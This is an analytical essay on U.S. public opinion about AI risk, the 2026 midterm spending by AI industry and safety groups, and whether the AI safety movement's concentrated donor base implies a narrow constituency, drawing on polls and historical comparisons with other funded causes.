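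Answers about extinction are much less reliable. One survey found that the median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, and another, with different wording, found 15%. AI Impacts argues that the true figure, if people have a settled view at all, must be well below 15%, because the public thinks nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are bigger threats. Pew asked Americans what effect AI was having in eight areas, such as health care and online shopping, and found that 35% to 49% were unsure in each. People who are unsure about AI's current effects are unlikely to have a firm estimate of the chance that it will cause human extinction.

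Pew measured a real change in opinion by asking the same question twice. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, while ChatGPT was becoming widely known. Concern grew by a similar amount among people who had heard a lot about AI and people who had heard a little.

### Opinion in 2026

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In the poll, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

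The share in the 2026 poll is 15 points higher than the 49% in the 2023 AIMS survey, but the real increase may be only about four points. Nearly a fifth of the AIMS respondents were uncertain, while almost everyone in the 2026 poll gave an opinion. Leaving out the uncertain respondents raises the 2023 share to 60% (49 of 81.5). The surveys also used different samples and wording, which could account for a four-point change.

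The difference between the parties may have changed more. In May 2023, about 70% of Trump's 2020 voters agreed that AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Biden's. In September 2026, 76% of Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans, 54%, thought AI was developing too fast. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't prove a reversal. But Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax by the time of the second poll, and some of his supporters may have adopted his view.

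Labow reports that 39% of people trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have no reason to switch parties over the issue, however worried they are.

### How much the issue mattered

Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. Its nearest category to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", never drew more than 1% in the months up to March 2024. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows the category at 1% or less in later rounds too, including one in which 30% named the government or poor leadership. The category could miss some concern about AI, since someone who feared losing a job to it might have answered "unemployment". But AIPI also conceded in 2023 that AI was "less salient as a political issue than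 other topics".

Extinction also ranked low among people's worries about AI. AI Impacts reported that in 2023 people thought most readily of misinformation, automation and the loss of privacy, and less often of losing control over AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, later found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, after job losses and harm to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. This finding is more credible because the foundation presumably hoped for a different one.

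Coxon's resignation brought the subject to a mass audience. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Americans were already souring on AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres. A Politico poll that month found that most people saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll measured agreement at the height of the publicity, and it doesn't show whether this risk had come to concern people more than jobs or power bills.

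Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered in the November 2026 midterm elections. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal polled people after the election, said AI ranked last, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

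Both results can be correct, because voters can call several issues major but have only one main reason for their vote. Someone who voted mainly on prices, but also thought about the data centre planned near her house, would count towards NBC's 56% but not Cygnal's 1%. NBC's figure also combines AI with data centres, so it includes people whose only complaint was their electricity bill. Although few of Cygnal's respondents voted mainly because of AI, they placed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers when asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on.

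### Which policies had wide support

The table ranks some of the policies and goals by support, using the polls above and three other sources. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* gives AIPI's result on a federal agency. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports on a sample of 2,444 adults, and AI Impacts lists the opposition to the same proposal and the results of two more polls on a pause.

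| Policy or goal | Support | Opposition | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | About 80% call it extremely or very important | Not comparable | AP-NORC, 2026 |
| Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | 70% | Not comparable | AIPI, 2023 |
| Pause some kinds of AI development for six months | 58% | 23% | YouGov, 2023 |
| Have a federal agency regulate AI | 56% | 14% | AIPI, 2023 |
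| Pause AI research temporarily | 51% | 25% | Rethink Priorities, 2023 |
| Enforce a pause on advanced AI research by law | 49% | 25% | AIPI, 2023 |
| Compete with China | Slightly under half call it extremely or very important | Not comparable | AP-NORC, 2026 |

Keeping AI under human control has the widest support, and Democrats and Republicans rate it about equally. But respondents could call every goal very important, and hardly anyone would say they wanted AI out of human control. Support was lower for measures that would bind a company or create a new agency, and just under half supported a legally enforced pause. Most people in 2023 supported a pause on some AI development but opposed a ban on AI, according to AI Impacts. Of these proposals, the federal agency is closest to the licensing plan that Blumenthal and Hawley put forward that year. Four times as many people supported the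 agency as opposed it, but 30% were unsure, so a campaign could have moved opinion substantially either way.

In 2026, people rated protecting workers about as highly as human control, and most wanted the government to limit environmental harm. Worker protection and environmental harm are not central concerns of AI safety policy. Chip export controls were an important part of AI safety work in Washington, but many of their supporters justify them as a way to compete with China, a goal that under half the public rated highly.

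### Members, volunteers and small donors

The published figures for AI safety groups mostly measure audiences. It is unclear how many paying members or regular volunteers PauseAI, ControlAI or Encode have. The closest figure is the attendance of about 300 at PauseAI's London protest. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, has had just over 8,000 views in total for its own YouTube channel's videos in 2025 and 2026. It also paid to appear in other people's videos, one of which drew 1.6 million views, and sponsored an episode of the popular science series SciShow that drew 1.8 million.

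These video views are poor evidence of a constituency. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, took ControlAI's money for the episode, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel covers AI safety, had a video that did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder", after which it reached 10 million views. Few of those viewers can have decided anything about AI policy because of a title.

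Paying for this kind of publicity is fairly new for a movement whose donors had long concentrated on universities, think tanks and officials. The Future of Life Institute has since funded 30 media projects on AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, California, requires the video makers it supports to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

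Donations to candidates come closer to a test of commitment. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress on AI safety, raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign, apparently more than any House candidate had raised so quickly. In *The AI midterms have already begun*, Hashim attributes some of it to long appeals on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people who worry about AI, where many commenters said they were giving the $7,000 maximum. At that rate, 172 people could have supplied the entire sum. These donors were spending their own money, so they were a constituency of a sort, but a small and fairly rich one.

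The industry's employees are the best-documented group of active supporters. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, backed by tech workers and teachers' unions, raised $11.7 million for its political work. Individual researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research also gave to campaigns. On the other side, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a staff revolt. This is rare evidence of supporters changing a powerful person's decision, though as his employees they had leverage that ordinary voters lack.

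### The cross-party declaration

In 2026 the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a declaration of priorities for AI policy. Its headings included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". Labour unions and a conservative think tank also signed. Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, said that AI was the only issue on which those four public figures were fighting for the same thing.

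The unions are the strongest evidence of a constituency because they are the only signatories with members, dues and experience of turning out voters. But a union's leaders can sign a statement without asking the members, and members may support it out of concern for jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. The statement's headings are also broad enough to cover both a licensing system and a law about layoffs, so the signatories could divide as soon as Congress took up a particular bill.

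The declaration was still hard to dismiss as the work of one party or one donor, because Sanders and Bannon had their own followers and neither needed the Future of Life Institute's money to reach them. Sanders went beyond the declaration's headings by proposing a ban on superintelligence.

### The midterms as a test

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws, announced about $100 million in funding when it launched in August 2025. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation, supports stricter rules through one super PAC for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. By June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group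 Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

Gage reports that Anthropic has since raised its contribution to $40 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the group from spending the money on elections. That condition has limited effect, because the group can use the gift for its other work and spend more of its unrestricted money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to the network. Anthropic, which has much to gain or lose from regulation, was therefore the largest known supporter of the group that campaigned for it.

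Estimates of total spending differ according to what they count:

- Curi put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October.
- Gage counts $72.3 million from AI-focused super PACs by 6 November, with $44.4 million of it from groups that favoured more safeguards and $27.9 million from the industry's side.
- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

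Supporters of regulation supplied 61% of the money, according to Gage's figures. Leading the Future had more to spend but kept just over $20 million in the bank. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th District, where Bores sought the Democratic nomination. He had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher. The industry defeated the candidate it had singled out, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show what voters thought of the issue.

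The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and shortly before the general election Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Such spending can buy goodwill with future members of Congress, but it can't show whether voters care about AI.

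Then the Democrats won by a landslide, flipping more than 40 House seats. Gage names nine candidates whom Public First backed. All four Democrats won, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only one of the five Republicans who did. Two groups further to the left, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, claimed to have beaten all 11 candidates they targeted. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total was ten people, nine of them Republicans.

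Party alone accounts for nearly all of these results. Gage names 24 general-election candidates whom the AI groups on either side backed or targeted. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 22 of them. The exceptions were Ricketts and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. The swing against Republicans cannot explain Gomez's defeat, but one race is too little evidence to establish that AI decided it.

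In several places money from both sides met in the same race, as Gage's results show.

| Race | Industry side | Safety or populist side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's 25th District | Backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat | Backed Scott Singer, a Republican | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st District | Backed Aaron Flint, a Republican | Opposed Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Backed Laurie Buckhout, a Republican | Opposed Buckhout | Buckhout lost |

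The industry's choice won in Florida and lost in the other two districts, and the Democrat won all three. These results don't isolate what voters thought of AI, because they reflect either which side spent its advertising money better or, if the two sides' advertising cancelled out, whatever else separated the candidates. Isolating voters' views on AI would require comparing candidates of the same party in similar districts, some of whom had campaigned on AI and some of whom had not.

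Commentators differed on how much AI affected the results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that opposition to data centres had helped shape important races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. His judgement carries more weight because he edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, and so had some reason to claim a victory for AI safety. He did think that the safety groups' success would make members of Congress less afraid of the industry's money.

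That fear may have been a better reason for the spending than winning seats. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because he didn't want a rich opponent to frighten candidates into silence. If his side succeeded, the effect would be on what candidates felt free to say, which election results would not measure.

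Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* also reported that Public First had routed support for a Colorado Democrat through a super PAC aimed at Latino voters. Public First may have thought that a Latino messenger would persuade those voters better than a national AI group could. Voters who saw the advertising could not easily tell that an AI safety group was behind it, so their response is not evidence that they supported AI safety.

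The clearest votes on anything related to AI were on 41 local ballot measures about data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them, so the industry lost 40. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the Newsweek webinar that Democratic and Republican areas had voted much the same way. Politicians had noticed the opposition. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

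These voters gave reasons such as electricity bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Persily thought wider anxiety about AI had influenced how people saw the buildings, but he warned against treating their practical complaints as irrational.

The votes could still slow AI down. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. But residents who object to a data centre's power bills might accept one if its owner paid those bills, and they would have no particular reason to demand safety tests for the models it runs.

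Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law in the first months of 2027 that requires testing, and government approval for the most powerful models. It would need Trump's signature.

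## Whether narrow funding implies a narrow constituency

Critics of the AI safety groups often moved from a fact about money to a conclusion about the public. Spiked thought the movement's ideas would have languished without its billionaires, and Weiss-Blatt called the donor network "top down". Neither set out the reasoning in full, but it needs four steps:

1. A few donors paid for most of the work on AI safety policy.
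2. A cause with many supporters attracts many donors.
3. AI safety policy therefore had few supporters.
4. Politicians lose interest in a cause with few supporters, so their attention to AI safety was bound to fade.

### Shares of money and numbers of donors

The argument is flawed because a few donors can pay for most of the work even when many people give. If 100,000 people give a cause $20 each and one billionaire gives it $50 million, the billionaire supplies 96% of the $52 million, yet the cause has 100,001 donors.

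Business lobbies also raise much of their money from a small share of their members. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, reports that about 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied roughly half of its money in the 1940s. In 1981 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 215,000 members, most of them small firms. The smallest paid $100 a year, while a handful of large corporations paid more than $75,000.

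There is no sign of a similar crowd of small donors behind AI safety's large donors in 2023. Individuals gave only about $2 million that year. In principle that could have come from 100,000 people giving $20 each, but the organisations that received most of the policy money were not asking the public for donations. So a few donors probably gave most of the money, and few people probably gave at all. It is less certain that many supporters would have produced many donors.

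### Why supporters seldom pay

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people may want something badly and still pay nothing for it. Someone who cares only about their own gain will contribute to a campaign if

p × b > c

where p is how much the contribution raises the chance of success, b is what success is worth to that person, and c is the cost. Take a law that would be worth $100 to each of 100 million people, and suppose that a $50 donation raises its chance of passing by one in ten million. The donation is worth $1,000 to the public as a whole, twenty times its cost. To the donor it is worth a thousandth of a cent. If the law passes, the donor benefits whether or not they gave, so the sensible selfish choice is to keep the $50. Economists call this free riding.

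A lower risk of catastrophe is an extreme case of a collective good, because nobody can reserve it for the people who paid. Olson's reasoning therefore predicts few small donors for AI safety policy, no matter how many people want it. But a person who cares about everyone's gain might well give, as many effective altruists do, if $50 produced $1,000 of total benefit. Olson's reasoning explains why most supporters don't give, though a cause with no supporters would also lack small donors.

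Olson thought that large groups could overcome free riding by compelling people to join, as some trade unions did, or by offering benefits only to members. The American Association of Retired Persons and its sister group for teachers offered such benefits, and their combined membership grew from about 750,000 in 1965 to 13 million in 1979. Walker attributed most of this growth to the medical insurance, discounts and tours available to members. A large membership can therefore overstate support for a group's politics, just as a short list of donors can understate it.

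Walker, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted to know why so many new groups had appeared in Washington if Olson was right. In 1980 and 1981 he surveyed 913 national associations that accepted members and took an interest in federal policy, and got usable answers from 564. He separated associations whose members shared an occupation from "citizen groups", which anyone could join. Half of the citizen groups in his sample had started since 1960.

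Few of the groups had solved the problem in either of Olson's ways. Only about 15% offered insurance, for instance. Instead they had found patrons outside their membership, meaning individuals, foundations, government agencies or other associations that gave them money.

| Type of group | Had outside money to get started | 1980 revenue from dues, publications and conferences | 1980 revenue from outside gifts and grants |
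|---|---|---|---|
| Business and private professions | 34% | 89% | 3% |
| Mixed | 56% | 74% | 19% |
| Public and nonprofit occupations | 60% | 63% | 24% |
| Citizen groups | 89% | 47% | 43% |

Rich individuals took the most risks on new groups. Of the groups that had ever had support from individuals, 42% had started with individuals as their only patrons, compared with 16% for foundations and 13% for government agencies. Groups that got their start from a foundation or an individual were also considerably more likely to be receiving money from the same kind of source years later. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn's early and continued funding of AI safety fits both patterns.

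Walker's figures do not show that the AI groups were typical, however. He asked whether a group had outside money, so a group with twenty patrons counts the same as a group with one. The average citizen group got 17% of its 1980 revenue from individuals' gifts and 13% from foundations, while CSET got at least 82% of its money from a single donor. His survey also reached only groups that had lasted until 1980. If groups without patrons closed sooner, the 89% overstates how many citizen groups began with a patron.

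Walker also left out university research centres and public interest law firms, which are closer to CSET than a membership association is. Such organisations have even less reason to collect small donations. CSET writes for officials and Horizon trains people to work for them, so neither has much to offer a member who sends $25. Finding such members is also expensive. Walker noted that a citizen group needs a fairly large staff from the start because its potential supporters are scattered and mostly strangers to one another. The likeliest explanation for a think tank's lack of small donors is therefore that it never sought them.

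The Center for AI Policy's failed appeal to the public in 2025 is some evidence that few people would pay for strict AI laws that year. It is better evidence than the list of Open Philanthropy's grantees, most of whom never appealed to the public. But *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a former employee's account, blames the group's own mistakes as well as the funders. The group hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lost two of its founding team. As a 501(c)(4) organisation, it also could not offer donors a tax deduction, and many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot easily give to such groups. By the former employee's rough estimate, that puts about 38% of American giving out of reach.

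### Five causes that began with few funders

Narrow funding does not imply narrow support, since it is not rare for a cause with a few early donors to turn out to have a large following. Five American causes show that the two are only loosely related.

| Cause | Early money | Wide support | When a main funder left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental law | Mostly the Ford Foundation | Already there | The best-known group replaced it with individual donors |
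| Conservative legal movement | A few conservative foundations | Already there for conservatism, though few voters followed legal theory | The movement had its own members and kept growing |
| Same-sex marriage | A small set of foundations | Came later | The funders stopped after winning |
| Housing reform | Open Philanthropy and some technology executives | Grew along with the funding | The main funder has stayed |
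| Nuclear security | MacArthur and a few other foundations | Large in the early 1980s, then much quieter | Other donors replaced only part of the money |

Environmental law is the closest parallel in how the money was divided. Between 1967 and 1971 lawyers founded the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and several similar organisations, which relied mainly on the Ford Foundation, according to *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015). Their lawsuits delayed the Alaskan oil pipeline by more than three years and helped push the pesticide DDT off the American market. Philanthropy Roundtable, a network of mostly conservative donors, cites a 1975 survey of 86 public interest law groups of all kinds in *Ford Invents Advocacy Philanthropy*. The groups had received $61 million from donors over five years, more than half of it from Ford. Open Philanthropy's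 share of AI safety grants in 2023 was 57% on the narrowest count, so AI safety depended on its largest donor about as much as public interest law had.

Ford shaped these groups as well as funding them. NRDC's founders were New York lawyers who had fought a power plant on the Hudson River, and they merged with a group of mostly Yale law students on Ford's recommendation, according to SNAC's *Natural Resources Defense Council*. But Ford was not always the first to fund them. The Center for Law and Social Policy began with grants from smaller foundations and got its first large Ford grant a year later, after some success in court, according to *Public interest law* (1976).

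The environmental movement had millions of supporters throughout this period. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, the year Ford Foundation money launched NRDC. An estimate of the movement's size based on the law groups' donors would have missed nearly all of them.

Ford cut back its support for public interest law firms in 1979, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Environmental Complex*. NRDC survived, but Bridgespan's *Profile* (2007) describes twenty years of limited growth, funded mainly by foundations. NRDC had 50,000 members in 1985, and two years later foundations still supplied 40% of its revenue. In 1995 it began to spend heavily on recruitment because it wanted political pressure behind its advocacy, and membership rose from 175,000 to 350,000 within a year. By 2005 it had revenue of $80 million, about 70% of it from individuals. The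 public support was there from the beginning, but small donors came in large numbers only when NRDC changed its strategy and spent money on recruiting them.

The conservative legal movement also had far more sympathisers than donors. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, the political scientist Steven Teles describes how a few foundations, above all the John M. Olin Foundation, paid for professorships, law-and-economics programmes and the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers. Millions of Americans voted for conservative presidents in the 1980s, but hardly any of them would have donated to a seminar on antitrust law. The Olin Foundation spent all its money, as its founder had wished, and closed in 2005. The Federalist Society had other donors by then and went on to gain tens of thousands of members. Teles also describes earlier conservative law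 firms that depended on business and achieved less, partly because they were too close to the companies that paid them, so having more donors does not help much if they all want the same thing.

Supporters of same-sex marriage started with much less public backing. Gallup found that 27% of Americans favoured legal recognition in 1996. From 2004 a small group of foundations pooled money for state campaigns, but voters in about 30 states approved bans. By 2015, when the Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal nationwide, support had reached 60%. The foundations then closed their joint fund because it had achieved its purpose. Inferring narrow support from the campaign's narrow funding would have been correct early on, but that support did not stay narrow.

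Housing reform is a useful comparison because it shares a donor with AI safety. Open Philanthropy was one of the first large institutions to fund the campaign to let developers build more homes in expensive cities. The campaign's supporters, who call themselves YIMBYs ("yes in my backyard"), have local chapters whose volunteers speak at planning meetings. California effectively ended single-family-only zoning in 2021. Open Philanthropy's funding therefore did not prevent a cause from gaining active members. Part of the difference from AI safety must come from the issue itself, since tenants notice high rent every month. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still funds housing reform, so nobody knows how the movement would cope without its money.

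Nuclear security lost its dominant donor after the MacArthur Foundation, which had helped pay for the 1991 task force on Soviet weapons, announced in 2021 that it would end its nuclear grants. By common estimates, it had been supplying close to half of the field's foundation money. Research groups lost income and staff, and newer funders filled only part of the gap. The cause had once been very popular, and a march for a nuclear freeze drew perhaps a million people to New York in June 1982. That support had not disappeared by 2021, but most of those people were no longer organised and could not replace MacArthur's funding.

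These cases show that a cause can have narrow funding and wide support, but they cannot show how often that happens, because historians tend to write about movements that achieved something. They would probably not have written about a cause that had two donors and no following and ended when the donors lost interest.

### How much a short list of donors should change a guess

How often causes with narrow and broad support have concentrated funding matters more here than any single case. Suppose there are 100 causes, half with narrow support and half with broad support. Concentrated funding is found in 80% of the narrow causes and 60% of the broad ones. These percentages are invented, but they assume, as the critics do, a real connection between concentrated funding and narrow support.

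Of the 50 narrow causes, 40 have concentrated funding. Of the 50 broad causes, 30 do. If you learn only that a cause has concentrated funding, the chance that its support is narrow is therefore 40 out of 70:

(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57

The discovery moves the estimate from 50% to 57%. A person who had no idea beforehand should still have very little idea afterwards.

The result depends mostly on how common concentrated funding is among causes with broad support. If only 10% of those causes had it, the same calculation would give 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 89%, and the critics would have a good argument. Nobody has counted how many do, but 10% looks too low, because Walker's survey suggests that outside patrons are normal for citizen groups, and environmental law shows that a popular cause can get most of its money from a single patron. *The Modern Legacy of Mobilizing Interest Groups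 in America*, a review of how scholars use the book that grew out of Walker's survey, argues that most later citations are cursory and that his findings on patrons deserve more attention.

Direct evidence of public opinion is much more informative than the donor list. Gallup's finding that hardly anyone named technology as the country's most important problem supports the critics, while the polls in which most people wanted AI to slow down support their opponents.

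### Whether political attention was bound to fade

The fall in attention to severe AI risks after 2023 is weak support for the critics, because Open Philanthropy was giving more at the time. The most direct cause was the election of a president who had promised to revoke Biden's order. Attention returned in 2026 with Coxon's resignation, when one donor still supplied more than half of the field's money. That return is hard to explain if narrow funding makes attention fade.

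Nuclear security followed a similar course. The public began to worry about nuclear war again after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when MacArthur was already winding down its grants in the field. The renewed worry came from the invasion and had little to do with funding.

The critics have a stronger case about organisations. Walker describes how Students for a Democratic Society grew from about 150 activists at a meeting in Michigan in 1962 to more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966. Its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers, which helped it employ more than 300 field workers. As the group turned towards revolution, the union stopped paying, and the national organisation collapsed almost at once despite its thousands of members. The movement against the Vietnam War held some of its largest demonstrations after that collapse. Losing a patron can end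 a group without ending its cause, and a reporter who follows only the group may wrongly conclude that the cause has ended too.

Walker's survey also suggests why some policies survive and others don't. More than half of its 46 groups representing the elderly began after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare, which gave millions of people benefits to defend. Biden's AI order created no comparable benefits, so few people outside the field had a personal reason to object when Trump revoked it. A policy like this may need organised supporters before it passes because it is unlikely to create many afterwards.

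### Whether the donors kept the constituency small

A more serious charge is that the narrow funding caused the narrow constituency. On this view, AI safety could have had a large following, but its donors preferred to fund work that did not need public support.

The best-known account of donors redirecting a movement is *The Price of Civil Rights*, by the political scientist Megan Ming Francis. After 1930, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) moved from its early campaign against lynching and mob violence towards a legal campaign against segregated schools. Francis argues that its funders, the largest of which was the American Fund for Public Service (known as the Garland Fund), used their financial leverage to bring about the change. She calls this "movement capture".

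The Rockefeller Archive Center applies her idea to the Ford Foundation in the late 1960s. Ford funded dozens of civil rights groups, but by far its largest grants went to two organisations, and it generally preferred education, research and litigation to direct action. According to Walker, foundation officials of the period made such choices because they wanted to provide "legitimate organizational channels" for the anger expressed in protests and riots. A foundation that thinks this way may sincerely support a movement's goals while making the movement less disruptive.

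Francis's case is about what a movement worked on, not how many people belonged to it. The NAACP's membership grew several times over during the 1940s, after the change she describes. Members may have joined for reasons unrelated to the school cases, but capture evidently did not keep the organisation small.

AI safety also differs from the NAACP because donors had no popular movement to capture. When Open Philanthropy began to fund the field in 2015, the people who worried about AI catastrophe were mostly researchers, philosophers and readers of a few websites. Critics fault the donors for not helping to build a movement.

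Campos and Schiff think the habit predates the large donors. AI safety researchers treated the danger mainly as a technical problem, whereas campaigners against climate change and factory farming presented theirs early on as social problems. Someone who worries about animals can stop eating meat, but someone who worries about AI can do little if the solution is technical. Campos and Schiff also say that the field's close ties to AI companies may limit its ability to fund work those companies would see as hostile. Campos is criticising the field from inside it, since he runs SaferAI, the ratings group that Tallinn funds.

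They give two examples of what the field lacked. The first is Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner with little money who won concessions from companies such as Revlon and McDonald's by threatening them with damaging advertisements while negotiating privately with their employees. The second is the "radical flank effect", in which militant activists make moderate ones look reasonable. Researchers disagree about whether radicals help or hurt on balance, and a field made up almost entirely of moderates cannot find out.

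Estimates of staffing and spending support the complaint. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimates that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate and says the ratio should be reversed. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* estimates that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, meaning efforts to persuade policymakers. The evidence is thin, because some funders do not publish political grants, and the second estimate has a range of 1% to 15%. Both writers also worked for the center, an advocacy group that had run out of money. But even at 15%, advocacy would be a small part of the total.

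According to the same account, the major funders employ about four times as many former academic researchers as advocacy experts. Grantmakers may find it easier to judge a research proposal than a plan to win over a congressional committee. They also tend to reward quick, visible results, and two years of meetings with congressional staff may produce none. The Center for AI Policy held more than 400 such meetings and got three offices to accept changes to draft bills, but its former employee concedes that nobody really knows what it achieved.

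The donors can reasonably reply that Open Philanthropy's old worry about grants that backfire applies more strongly to a public campaign, which is harder to reverse than a research paper. Campaigning can tie an issue to one party, as happened with climate change, and first impressions are difficult to correct. The Center for AI Policy's former employee accepts that these risks justify a higher standard for advocacy grants, but not one as high as the funders have set.

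Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, defended insider work in *lukeprog's quick takes*, a series of personal posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He credited most of the concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who had worked for years "mostly behind-the-scenes". His examples of this progress included government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI models, AI companies' own safety policies and export controls on chips. He thought public argument could achieve only limited results while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths.

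Muehlhauser's list is a good defence of what the money bought, but it also shows the weakness of working without a constituency. A company can rewrite its own safety policy, and a new president can loosen export controls, without consulting people who would object. Muehlhauser called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and he encouraged people with stark views to argue them "loudly and repeatedly". If he was right about the barrier, a few per cent of the money looks like too little to spend on building political will, unless the donors had good reason to think that spending more would fail or backfire.

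The donors did fund some advocacy. Open Philanthropy made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, including for its lobbying arm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the Center for AI Policy more than once. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that progress in AI had increased the "political appetite for related advocacy and communications" and led to promising new projects. By then the largest donors had become more willing to pay for persuasion, but governments had first taken up the subject two years earlier.

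The Future of Life Institute is the best evidence that the donors' caution was only part of the problem. Buterin's gift meant it did not need Open Philanthropy's approval, and it believed in public campaigning. Yet it did not build a mass membership, and its media programme came later. It may have made the same mistake as the others, since it too drew its leaders from universities and the technology industry. Or a large following may have been out of reach in 2023, when most people had never used an AI system and the dangers were still mostly predictions. Both explanations are probably partly true, and money alone would not have solved either problem quickly. Even NRDC, which already had a sympathetic public, took 25 years to start recruiting members on a large scale.
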